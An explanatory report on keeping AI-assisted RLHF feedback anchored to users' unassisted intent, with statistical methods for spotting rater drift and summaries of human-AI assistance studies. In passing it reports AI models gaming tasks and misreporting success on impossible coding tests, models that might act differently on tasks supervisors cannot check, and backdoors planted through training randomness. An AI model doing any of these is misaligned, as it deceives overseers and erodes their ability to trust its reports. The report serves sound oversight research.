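# Methods for anchoring AI-assisted feedback to unassisted human intent

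## How AI-assisted feedback can depart from what the user wants

Companies train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people mark a model's outputs as good or bad and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people approved. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. When the output is a large piece of software or a summary of several hundred pages, they often cannot, at least in the time they have, so developers have begun to give them a second AI model to help them judge. This help can improve their judgments, but it can also gradually shift them towards something nobody asked for, without anyone noticing.

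The *user* is the person whose intention the AI system should serve. A *rater* judges outputs on the user's behalf, and is sometimes the user. The *assistant* is the AI that helps a rater judge, for example by finding evidence, writing a critique or recommending a verdict. A judgment is *unassisted* if the rater reaches it without seeing anything the assistant produced about the case, and *assisted* otherwise.

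### How ratings train a model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the procedure into three steps. First, raters give feedback on a sample of the model's outputs, often by picking the better of two answers to the same question and sometimes by accepting or rejecting an output. Second, the developers fit a separate *reward model*, which gives each output a number, the reward, so that these numbers predict the raters' choices as closely as possible. Third, they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

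For paired answers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the usual choice. If the reward model assigns the rewards r(A) and r(B) to two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

When two responses have equal rewards, raters should prefer each one half the time. If one response's reward is a point higher, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. When raters give accept-or-reject verdicts, the reward can more directly represent the probability that a rater accepts.

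Training produces far more outputs than people could rate, so the reward model rates them instead. This gives each human rating a large influence on training. The reward model learns to predict raters' approval, and as Casper and colleagues point out, a model in training can exploit any difference between what is good and what raters evaluate as good. Many random rating errors average out when developers fit the reward model to thousands of ratings. But if raters consistently err in the same direction, the error becomes part of what the reward model predicts, and the third step trains the model toward it.

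### Help for the raters

Raters make some mistakes because they have little time, their attention fades, or they sometimes aren't shown the information they need. Many are also paid by the item, which rewards haste. Casper and colleagues think better working methods can ease these problems, but they consider it a fundamental problem that people judge difficult tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time.

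That last problem grows as models improve. The tasks that AI can attempt keep getting harder, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Jan Leike, who has worked on the problem at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, expected RLHF to start failing when the first level of difficulty passed the second (Leike, 2023, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*). In January 2026 he still thought that people could read and understand what models produced, but he also reported, in *Alignment is not solved*, that his team had spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising hard tasks without crisp answers and had made little progress. By October, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) described the human as "fast becoming the weak link", observing that oversight still ultimately rests on human judgment while outputs keep getting longer,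 more complex and more strategically optimised.

An assistant makes the rater's job easier. Programmers are poor at finding bugs, but one who reads "this input makes line 40 fail" can check the claim in a minute. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes several aids of this kind: chapter summaries for raters who must judge the summary of a book they have not read, quotations and links for raters who check facts, and written criticism of a model's output, which Saunders and colleagues tested on summaries. An assistant may go further and give raters a conclusion. The one in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) could show raters its judgment, its evidence and reasoning, its confidence, or some combination of these.

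The assistant is itself a trained model, so someone has to judge its work too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes to do this by repeating the procedure, which it calls *recursive reward modeling*. The user first trains a model, A₁, on a task she can judge alone. A₁ then helps her evaluate the outputs of A₂, which learns a harder task; A₂ helps her evaluate A₃, and so on. The paper gives the example of a model that learns to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so helper models extract the plot, check the grammar, trace character development and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train a helper for each in the same way. A commenter on the announcement, *New safety research agenda*, said that Paul Christiano had already suggested applying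 reward modeling recursively.

The scheme rests on the assumption that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues use an analogy from logic to show how far this might extend. A user who judges alone can settle claims of the form "there is an x that passes my check". With one assistant, she can settle claims of the form "there is an x such that, for every objection y, x survives". One model proposes x, the assistant looks for the most damaging y, and she only has to judge whether that objection holds. Each further level of assistance adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a December 2022 essay, Leike defended the assumption with everyday cases, such as comparing smartphones, which is much easier than building one. He also listed exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell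 whether the pills contain what the label promises, and the market fills up with bad ones. An output that someone has built to deceive is also harder to evaluate than an honest one. For example, control over the randomness in training is enough to plant a backdoor in a model, and an evaluator who has never heard of this will not look for a backdoor there.

Leike and colleagues (2018) note that when a user splits up the evaluation, the parts must cover everything she cares about. If the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the outcome, the next model may push that aspect in any direction. They also note that the user's share of the work shrinks with every level, as she leaves more details to the automated systems once she trusts them. They leave open whether the systems' errors accumulate from one level to the next.

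By 2023, reducing the human share of evaluation had become a goal. In the talk with the two curves, Leike said the ambition was for machines to do all the cognitive labour of evaluation, so that people could concentrate on expressing their preferences. He had good reason to want this, because people in a complicated setting cannot say what they prefer until they understand what is going on, and a machine could work that out for them.

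Facts from the machine are hard to separate from preferences of the person, attractive as that division of labour is, because the choice of which facts to report can influence what the person prefers. Suppose a critique of a summary consists of one true line, "omits the third-quarter figures". Including it suggests that those figures matter, and a rater who reads two hundred critiques like it is being taught what to care about, even if every one is true. OpenAI described the general risk in 2022, listing among the limitations of its approach that assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 interview, Daniel Filan asked Leike whether the first round of training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people, who would then use those critiques and get better at picking out more of the same. Leike called this a valid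 concern and one of the key things to find out. He also worried that a model might recognise which tasks are beyond its supervisors and behave differently on them.

### Corrected mistakes and drift

A difference between the verdicts raters reach with the assistant and without it is not by itself evidence that the assistant has led them away from what the user wants, because an assistant is useful only if it changes some verdicts.

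Suppose a rater can only accept or reject, and the intended verdict is the one that follows from the true facts and the user's own standard. If the rater's assisted and unassisted verdicts on a case differ, exactly one of them matches the intended verdict, so assistance has either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Comparing the two sets of verdicts gives only the combined number of corrections and new mistakes. For example, suppose the verdicts differ on 8 cases in 100. If 7 of those are corrections and 1 is a new mistake, accuracy has risen by 6 points. If 3 are corrections and 5 are new mistakes, it has fallen by 2 points. The acceptance rate may not help either, because it stays the same if assistance turns five wrong acceptances into rejections and five correct rejections into acceptances. The comparison also misses any mistakes that raters make both with and without assistance.

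*Drift* is a systematic movement of assisted judgments away from what the user intends. Correcting mistakes is not drift, and neither are occasional slips, which hardly affect the reward model. Measuring drift against the user's intention is stricter than measuring it against the raters' former habits, but also harder, because nobody can look the intention up. Detecting drift therefore requires a *reference*, a set of judgments to compare with the assisted ones. Unassisted judgments are the easiest reference to obtain, but they are only a stand-in for the user's intention.

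A related term is *over-reliance*, which means that a rater follows the assistant where it is wrong and so does worse than he would have alone. Over-reliance can produce drift if the assistant's errors tend in one direction, but drift can also arise without it, as the critique about the third-quarter figures suggests.

People disagree about which kinds of influence on a person's judgment are legitimate. In a comment thread on *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, one participant took a person's intent to mean the values she would hold on reflection, while another took it to mean her current preferences. An assistant that argued her out of a preference might serve her intent under the first definition but override it under the second.

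### The editor's summaries

An example with fixed numbers lets us compare the methods for countering drift. Suppose an editor wants an AI to write short, accurate summaries of long reports. She cannot read them all, so raters accept or reject each summary for her, and the developers train the summarising model on their verdicts. Before deciding, each rater sees an AI assistant's critique of the summary and recommended verdict. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) similarly describes the general problem as a yes-or-no question that has an answer, though the people deciding it usually cannot find out what it is.

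The example avoids some real difficulties by having one user with a plain wish. Leike and colleagues likewise set aside the questions of whose preferences should count and how to weigh them against each other, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that even the phrase "human values" is notoriously imprecise. The editor in the example knows what she wants and could state it in a sentence, but AI-assisted feedback can still drift away from it.

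The raters handle 10,000 summaries a month. About 8,000 of them are *easy cases*, which a rater can judge reliably alone in the time normally allowed. The other 2,000 are *hard cases*, which a rater can't judge reliably under those conditions, for example because the source is very long or the summary depends on a technical appendix. The example uses four test drifts with invented rates.

Under *general leniency*, assistance changes 5% of all verdicts to acceptances, so raters accept 500 summaries a month that they would have correctly rejected without it. This might happen because the assistant words its criticism mildly and recommends acceptance too readily.

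*Hard-case leniency* affects only the hard cases, where the rater can check little for himself and relies on the recommendation. In these cases, assistance wrongly changes 10% of verdicts to acceptances. That is 200 verdicts a month, or 2% of all verdicts, which makes it the smallest of the four by volume.

Under the *changed standard*, the raters get the facts right but don't judge the summaries by the editor's standard. The assistant's critiques contain no factual errors, but they keep listing omissions and never mention length, so the raters come to value completeness over brevity. They accept long summaries that the editor would send back, and reject short ones that leave out only what she would be happy to omit. This changes 4 in 100 verdicts, or 400 a month, on easy and hard cases alike.

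With the *moved reference*, raters also apply the changed standard when they judge without the assistant. The same 400 verdicts a month depart from what the editor wants, but a rater who rejudges the summary without the assistant now departs from it in the same way.

| Test drift | Easy cases affected per month | Hard cases affected per month | Total | Same error in unassisted judgments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
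| General leniency | 400 | 100 | 500 | No |
| Hard-case leniency | 0 | 200 | 200 | No |
| Changed standard | 320 | 80 | 400 | No |
| Moved reference | 320 | 80 | 400 | Yes |

The counts describe the verdicts before any retraining. Once the developers train the summarising model on those verdicts, it learns to write longer summaries under the changed standard. The raters like longer summaries, so their acceptance rate rises.

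Researchers have proposed five methods to prevent or detect drift. Spot checks compare raters' unassisted verdicts on a sample of cases with assisted ones. Planted errors are flaws that checkers insert into outputs so they know in advance what a careful rater should find. Sandwiching compares non-experts who have an assistant with experts who can judge the same cases well. A consistency requirement compares verdicts that raters reach with much assistance to those they reach with less, and treats unexplained differences as a warning. A veto lets the user reject a conclusion that raters reached with the assistant's help.

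## Checking assisted judgments against unassisted ones

A spot check of the editor's summaries needs a few hundred extra, unassisted verdicts a month. That number is easy to calculate, but deciding who should give the verdicts is harder, and telling a harmful shift from a useful one is harder still.

### From sample to test

The developers start by drawing summaries at random from the month's 10,000, rather than picking the ones that look doubtful, because the result has to hold for the summaries they leave out. Raters should not know which summaries are in the sample when they give their assisted verdicts, or they may take more care over those. A rater then judges each sampled summary without the critique or the recommendation, under the same instructions and time limit. The developers then pair the two verdicts on each summary.

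Some verdicts will differ even if the assistant has no effect, because people disagree with each other, and with themselves, about borderline summaries. But disagreements of that sort should fall about equally on both sides. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether they do. Let L be the number of pairs in which only the assisted verdict is an acceptance, and S the number in which only the unassisted verdict is. The test statistic is

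(L − S)² / (L + S).

The statistic is calculated only from pairs that disagree. If assistance causes no net shift, it exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples, so by convention a larger value counts as evidence that the disagreements go in one direction more often than the other.

Suppose raters disagree at random on 10 summaries in 100, 5 in each direction. General leniency turns another 5 in 100 into acceptances, so 10% of summaries now show disagreement toward acceptance and 5% toward rejection. In a sample of 300 pairs, the developers can expect L = 30 and S = 15, which gives 225/45 = 5.0 and passes the threshold. But if by chance they get 27 and 17, the statistic is only 2.3 and they will fail to detect the leniency.

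The chance of detecting a real lean is the *power* of the test. If p is the combined share of disagreements (here 0.15) and d is the difference between the two kinds (here 0.05), the number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. The developers would need about 470 pairs. With 300 pairs the power is about 61%, so they would miss general leniency in roughly two months out of five. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) gives a slightly different approximation, which comes to 455 pairs. Smaller drifts take many more pairs to detect, about 1,570 if leniency affected 2.5 verdicts in 100 instead of 5.

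Statisticians differ on which version of the test to use when there are few disagreements. Düvel and Kopiez prefer an exact calculation from the binomial distribution. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it is so cautious that it misses real differences. They compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, allowing a false alarm rate of 5%. The exact test's rate always stayed below 4%, while the simple formula above sometimes exceeded 5% but never reached 5.4%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, or the simple formula if that small excess is acceptable. The choice can change whether a result counts as significant. In one of their examples, 16 of 161 cancer patients changed for the better after a treatment and 6 for the worse. The simple formula gives a p-value of 0.033, below the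 usual 0.05 threshold, and the exact test gives 0.053, above it.

The 5% false-alarm rate also assumes that the developers fix the sample size in advance and test once. If they check the results ten times as the pairs come in, and stop as soon as the statistic passes 3.84, they will raise a false alarm in about 19% of the months in which nothing is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method whose statistical guarantee holds however often the developers check the results. People audit a limited number of machine labels, selected partly on the basis of the machine's own judgments.

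McNemar's test only detects a difference between the rates of the two kinds of disagreement, so it can miss a changed standard however large the sample. If the changed standard's 4 wrong verdicts in 100 are split evenly between acceptances of long summaries and rejections of short ones, both rates rise to 7%, leaving no difference to detect. Total disagreement rises from 10% to 14%, but the developers will only notice if they know the usual level, for example because they have had two unassisted raters judge the same summaries. A spot check can still find the change if they guess that it involves length. They can then compare the disagreements in which the assisted verdict favoured length with those in which it favoured brevity. These would be 9% and 5%, a difference that about 685 pairs would detect with 80% power.

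### Who gives the unassisted verdict

Developers can use separate groups of raters, one with the assistant and one without. They can also have each rater judge a summary alone and then again with help, or judge it both ways some weeks apart.

Separate groups of raters are the most effective way to keep the assistant's influence out of the reference, because the unassisted raters never see its output on any case in the study. But strict and mild raters will disagree with or without the assistant. If this raises random disagreement from 5% to 10% in each direction, the developers need about 780 pairs instead of 470 to detect general leniency. They must also assign raters to groups at random, or a group of milder raters will look like drift. With practice, assisted raters may learn from the critiques what to look for, while unassisted raters get better at searching, so the comparison includes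 the effects of this practice as well as the assistant's effect on the current case.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with separate groups of crowdworkers, 410 people in all, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the Covid pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for what people talked about, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

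The control group saw only the excerpt. A second group also saw a line of labels suggested by the language model GPT-4. A third saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the form. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. With suggestions, this overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form showed them. For labels that all five people chose, the overlap rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and it was highest when the labels were already highlighted.

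Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text, although its own answers were the same in both comparisons. A second model, Llama 3.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions had influenced the raters. The suggestions also changed what the labels showed about the conversations. The control group applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while people who had seen GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19, which moved it from the least common personal motive for vaccination to a tie for second most common.

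None of the usual quality controls would have revealed this. Crowdworkers failed 11.6% of the questions that tested whether they understood the task, with no significant difference between groups. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident. They also agreed with each other more, which researchers often take as a sign of reliable labels. The assisted groups took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for the control group, though they also had to rate the suggestions.

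It is less clear whether the shift was drift. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more closely (an F1 of 0.62) than either did with the unassisted crowd. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that on some labels a model may apply a different concept from the one people have in mind. If so, the suggestions led crowdworkers to adopt the models' interpretation. But the labels were open to interpretation, and untrained crowdworkers agreed only poorly to moderately about them, so some of the changes may have been corrections. The community workers who wrote the labels had also labelled quotes from these conversations, and their judgments would come closest to the user's intention. The experiment used the unassisted crowd as its standard instead, so it shows that the suggestions had a very large influence but not how much of that influence was unwelcome. Schroeder and colleagues also acknowledge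 that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do.

Having each rater answer alone first removes differences between people from the comparison. The unassisted answer has to come first because raters can't deliberately forget a recommendation they have seen. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages, describes annotators who see the model's output only after recording their own judgment. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment on the more common order, in which people see the machine's verdict first and then confirm or change it. Participants usually agreed with the verdict, even when it was wrong.

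In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used participants' initial answers as a baseline for measuring how AI arguments affect human judgment. Participants chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true (for example, about a nuclear fusion record) and rated their confidence. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which was sometimes true and sometimes false (a "consultancy"). Everyone then answered again.

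| Form of help | Judges | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 19 | 4 | 41% | 58% | 9.8 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 16 | 18 | 51% | 49% | 0.1 |

The pairs here record whether an answer was right, so if the changes lean one way, accuracy has changed. Debate improved accuracy, and the result remained significant (p = 0.028) after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. Consultancy changed more verdicts, 34 out of 80, but the changes cancelled out. Those judges' confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The net change in accuracy alone therefore does not show how much consultancy affected the judges.

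No group in the study answered twice with nothing in between, so it's hard to say how many judges would have changed their answers anyway. The debate group started at 41% accuracy, and its score would have risen towards the 50% expected by chance if many of its members had guessed again. Guessing can't explain the full rise to 58%, but it may explain part of it. Another 89 judges answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, so they couldn't repeat their first answer. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, which was not significant, and because the questions differed, Carro and colleagues could no longer pair the answers.

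Results with AI judges were mixed. Among models with no belief planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not quite significant. Developers who want to replace human judges with a cheap model can't assume it will respond to arguments as people do.

Asking raters for a first answer before they see the assistant's recommendation can distort the measurement of the assistant's effect. A rater who has just rejected a summary may not want to reverse himself a minute later, which would make the measured effect smaller than in ordinary work, where he gives no first answer. He also reads the summary twice, and may change his verdict because of something he noticed the second time. The editor's spot check would therefore describe raters who form their own view first, while the other 9,500 or so verdicts a month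 come from raters who see the recommendation immediately.

Judging the same summaries weeks apart avoids the immediate commitment. The developers can have raters judge half of the summaries with help first and the other half without help first, so that practice affects both kinds of verdict equally. The main worry is then memory, because a rater who remembers the critique's remark about the missing third-quarter figures is not really judging unassisted, and people tend to remember striking errors. Raters' standards may also change between sessions. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites research in which people refined their criteria as they graded, partly in response to the outputs they saw.

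*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) illustrates the problem of order on a small scale. Two annotators checked 40 texts with a model's sentiment and emotion labels in view, and agreed with each other and with the model 70–80% of the time. When they later worked without the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels. But the annotators had already seen how the model applied the categories, which could have kept agreement high. The sample was also too small to reveal a modest drift.

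For the editor, separate groups of raters look like the safest choice, even at 780 pairs. The developers can offset random differences between raters by paying for a larger sample. If the same raters give both verdicts, commitment and memory make those verdicts more similar, which hides drift that a larger sample wouldn't reveal.

### Better discernment or a different threshold

If raters accept more summaries with the assistant than without it, they may have become better at recognising good summaries, or they may have become more lenient. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, distinguishes between these explanations.

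Treat a bad summary as the signal and a rejection as the report of one. The *hit rate* H is the share of bad summaries that a rater rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of good summaries that he rejects. The theory assumes that each summary gives the rater some amount of evidence that it is bad, that this evidence is higher on average for bad summaries, and that he rejects when it passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how far apart the evidence for good and bad summaries lies, in units of its spread. The *criterion*, c, measures where he puts the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

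d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z(x) is the value below which a share x of the standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. In this setting, a positive c means the rater is lenient, or reluctant to reject.

Suppose a rater working alone rejects 80% of bad summaries and 20% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. With one assistant, he rejects 90% of the bad and 10% of the good. His d′ rises to 2.56 because he is better at telling them apart, and c stays at 0. With another assistant, he rejects 60% of the bad and 8% of the good. His d′ is 1.66, so he tells good from bad no better than he did alone, but his c rises to 0.58 because he accepts more summaries of both kinds.

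Accuracy alone would not reveal this. If one summary in five is bad, the lenient rater's accuracy rises from 80% when he works alone to about 86% with assistance, even though he passes twice as many bad summaries. It rises because good summaries are common and he now accepts nearly all of them.

Calculating d′ and c requires knowing which summaries are good, and a plain spot check does not establish that. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had correct answers to compare against. An American court can grant a default judgment when a person who is sued does not respond. In Los Angeles, court staff have about four minutes to check each debt-collection request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and cites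 supporting passages from the case files.

Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and were then randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The analysis compared 204 reviews from each group, matched by case. Three trained research assistants had independently labelled every case beforehand, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

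Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. The gains were largest where the work meant searching through documents. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing, and from 86% to 95% on the balance of the debt. It rose only from 90% to 91% on whether the sum requested matched the original complaint. The students' confidence rose by about 2 points out of 100, which was not significant.

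Worledge and colleagues report rejection rates from which d′ and c can be calculated for three kinds of defect. In each pair of figures, the first is for students working alone and the second for students with the assistant.

| Defect | Defective cases in 204 reviews | Defective cases rejected | Valid cases rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out a judgment | 11 | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% | 1.53 → 2.26 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
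| Reduces the sum | 18 | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% | 1.76 → 2.90 | 0.60 → −0.11 |
| Requires an amended complaint | 44 | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% | 1.58 → 2.14 | −0.29 → −0.16 |

Discernment improved for all three, but there were few defective cases. The rise from 73% to 82% in the top row is one more correct rejection out of 11.

The bottom row shows how a plain spot check could mislead. Students working alone rejected nearly a third of the valid cases, and the assistant's main effect was to correct that. On this count, students working alone accepted about 57% of the cases, and students with the assistant about 67%. Someone with only the two sets of verdicts would see a lean towards acceptance of almost ten points, twice the size of general leniency, and might well conclude that the assistant was making people careless.

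The assisted students followed some wrong recommendations on cases that unassisted students got right. This over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement, and the assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But the trial lasted four hours, and Worledge and colleagues warn that reviewers who use the assistant for months may come to rely on it too much or too little.

The court's record would have been a poor reference. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none for failing the requirements that Worledge and colleagues audited, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment. Judged against that record, an assistant that helped staff catch all six would seem to make them too strict.

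*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to the advice itself. A hit means following correct advice and a false alarm means following wrong advice, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. A high d′ means that people can tell good advice from bad, while c reflects how willing they are to follow any advice. When separate groups give the assisted and unassisted judgments, there is no first answer, so the rates must be calculated from the difference between the groups. Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends accepting some summaries, and 20% of unassisted raters accept them but 40% of assisted raters do. The advice could have changed the answers of 80 raters in 100 and it changed 20, so the false-alarm rate is 0.25. If correct advice raises agreement from 60% to 90%, it changes 30 answers out of a possible 40, so the hit rate is 0.75. These rates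 give a d′ of 1.35 and a c of 0. Raters who would otherwise have disagreed with the advice follow it three times as often when it is correct as when it is wrong, but they still follow wrong advice a quarter of the time.

### Correcting totals with a small sample

The developers can also use a random sample of unassisted verdicts to correct the figures they calculate from all the assisted ones. Suppose raters with the assistant accept 80% of the month's summaries, and the editor wants to know how many they would have accepted without it. Collecting 10,000 unassisted verdicts would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, while relying on 500 alone would give only a rough answer and ignore the information in the assisted verdicts.

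*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. In the simplest version, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out, the cheap labels provide a first estimate and the small sample provides a correction:

estimate = average assisted verdict over all summaries + average of (unassisted − assisted) in the sample.

An acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. Under general leniency, 10% of the sampled pairs have an acceptance only with assistance and 5% only without it, so the average difference is −5 points and the corrected acceptance rate is 75%. This difference is the negative of the lean, (L − S)/n. McNemar's test checks whether the lean could be zero, and prediction-powered inference subtracts it to correct the rate.

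A refined version gives the assisted verdicts a weight, λ, and uses them as a *control variate*. Suppose that, by luck, assisted raters accepted 83% of the sampled summaries, against 80% overall. The sample then contains too many good summaries, so its unassisted acceptance rate is probably too high as well. To remove some of this error, the developers multiply the 3-point gap by λ and subtract the result from the unassisted rate. The best weight for this example is about 0.6, so they subtract 1.8 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the cheap labels are biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the small sample on its own.

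How much this saves depends on how well the assisted labels predict the unassisted ones. According to Chen and colleagues, the number of unassisted labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the two. If R² is 0.5, half as many are needed. In the editor's case, R² is only about a third, even though assisted and unassisted verdicts agree on 85% of summaries. Raters accept most summaries, so many of the verdicts would match by chance. Combined with the assisted verdicts, her 500 unassisted verdicts give the same precision as about 730 unassisted verdicts alone, and the margin of error on the acceptance rate shrinks from 3.8 points to 3.1. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* reports savings of a similar order from combining human and AI judgments of which of two models gives better answers. The method needed up to 12.2% fewer human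 annotations with an off-the-shelf AI evaluator, and up to 24.8% fewer with one trained for the task.

The correction is of limited use for training because it corrects an average, while the developers fit the reward model to individual verdicts. They know that about 5% of verdicts are wrongly lenient, but not which ones.

The correction also carries over every error in the reference judgments, which is a serious problem in hard cases. In the default-judgment trial, assisted students had a 67% acceptance rate on defects that require an amended complaint. Correcting that rate by the unassisted students' verdicts would lower it to about 57%, further from the 78% of cases that should have been accepted according to the research assistants' labels.

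## What checks on easy cases show about hard cases

Raters' unassisted verdicts are a good reference for the 8,000 easy summaries but a poor one for the 2,000 hard ones, so the developers could run the spot check on easy cases only. That check can miss problems in the hard cases, which are the main reason they introduced the assistant, so a clean result may not hold for all 10,000.

### The assumption behind an easy-case check

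A check that finds no problem on easy cases is informative about hard ones only if the assistant influences raters the same way on both. The share of verdicts that assistance wrongly turns into acceptances must be roughly the same for easy and hard cases.

General leniency fits this assumption. It affects 5 verdicts in 100 in both groups, so 470 pairs of verdicts on easy summaries detect it as well as 470 pairs from the whole month. Hard-case leniency doesn't fit, because it changes no verdicts on easy cases and leaves only the random disagreements, 5 in 100 in each direction. McNemar's test then raises an alarm in about 5% of samples, as it would if the assistant did no harm. A bigger sample doesn't help, even if raters rejudge all 8,000 easy summaries. Twelve monthly checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one alarm, the same as with a harmless assistant.

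Sampling from all 10,000 summaries helps only a little, because leniency on hard cases changes so few verdicts overall. A check with 470 pairs would catch it about one time in four, and catching it 80% of the time would take about 2,350 pairs. Even if a check did find a lean towards acceptance on hard cases, the reason could be that the assistant is correcting mistakes.

### Why the influence may differ

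A rater who can't check a critique against the source has to trust it or guess. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reports that people without expertise rely more on AI advice, often inappropriately, as tasks become more complex. In a simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on hard tasks with a poor AI, or 0.16 with a good one. Because the agents were simulated, these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure how people behave.

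People may also stop noticing that a case is beyond them. In the experiment behind *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants received AI advice that was usually wrong. They said "I don't know" less often, gave answers that were more often incorrect, and felt more confident. When accuracy earned them nothing, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer better. The editor's developers could add a "can't tell" option to the rating form and check whether raters use it less on hard summaries once they have the assistant.

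In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 lay participants and then selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model's accuracy was 37.7% on these questions, compared with 68.9% on the full test set. People's unassisted accuracy was also lower, at 28.4% compared with 49.9%, so people were less able to check the model on the questions it was more likely to get wrong.

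Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers to these questions, with explanations. When the model was right, they were 17.4 points more accurate than unassisted people. When it was wrong, the difference was 5.3 points and not significant. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, which requires people to do worse with assistance than alone. A third condition, in which people answered only parts of each question, showed no such asymmetry. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, also found that over-reliance depends on what the assistant displays.

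Models can both know less and behave worse on hard tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests of two models on impossible coding tasks from earlier in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. An assistant that must recommend a verdict on a summary it can't assess may likewise give a confident recommendation without any basis.

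Training could make this worse. Leike worried in 2023 that a model might learn to tell which tasks its supervisors can evaluate. If an assistant learned this, training it on people's approval would reward it for being accurate when they can check its recommendations and for sounding plausible when they can't. People checking easy cases would then see only the assistant's good behaviour.

### Looking for a trend

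The developers could sort the easy cases by difficulty and see whether the lean towards acceptance grows. Suppose they make four groups of 2,000, and the lean from easiest to hardest is 0, 2, 4 and 6 in 100. Extending this trend one step predicts a lean of 8 in 100 for the hard cases. Fitting a straight line would detect this slope with 80% power from about 2,000 pairs, 500 in each group. Detecting a slope half as steep would require about 7,200 pairs, nearly every easy summary.

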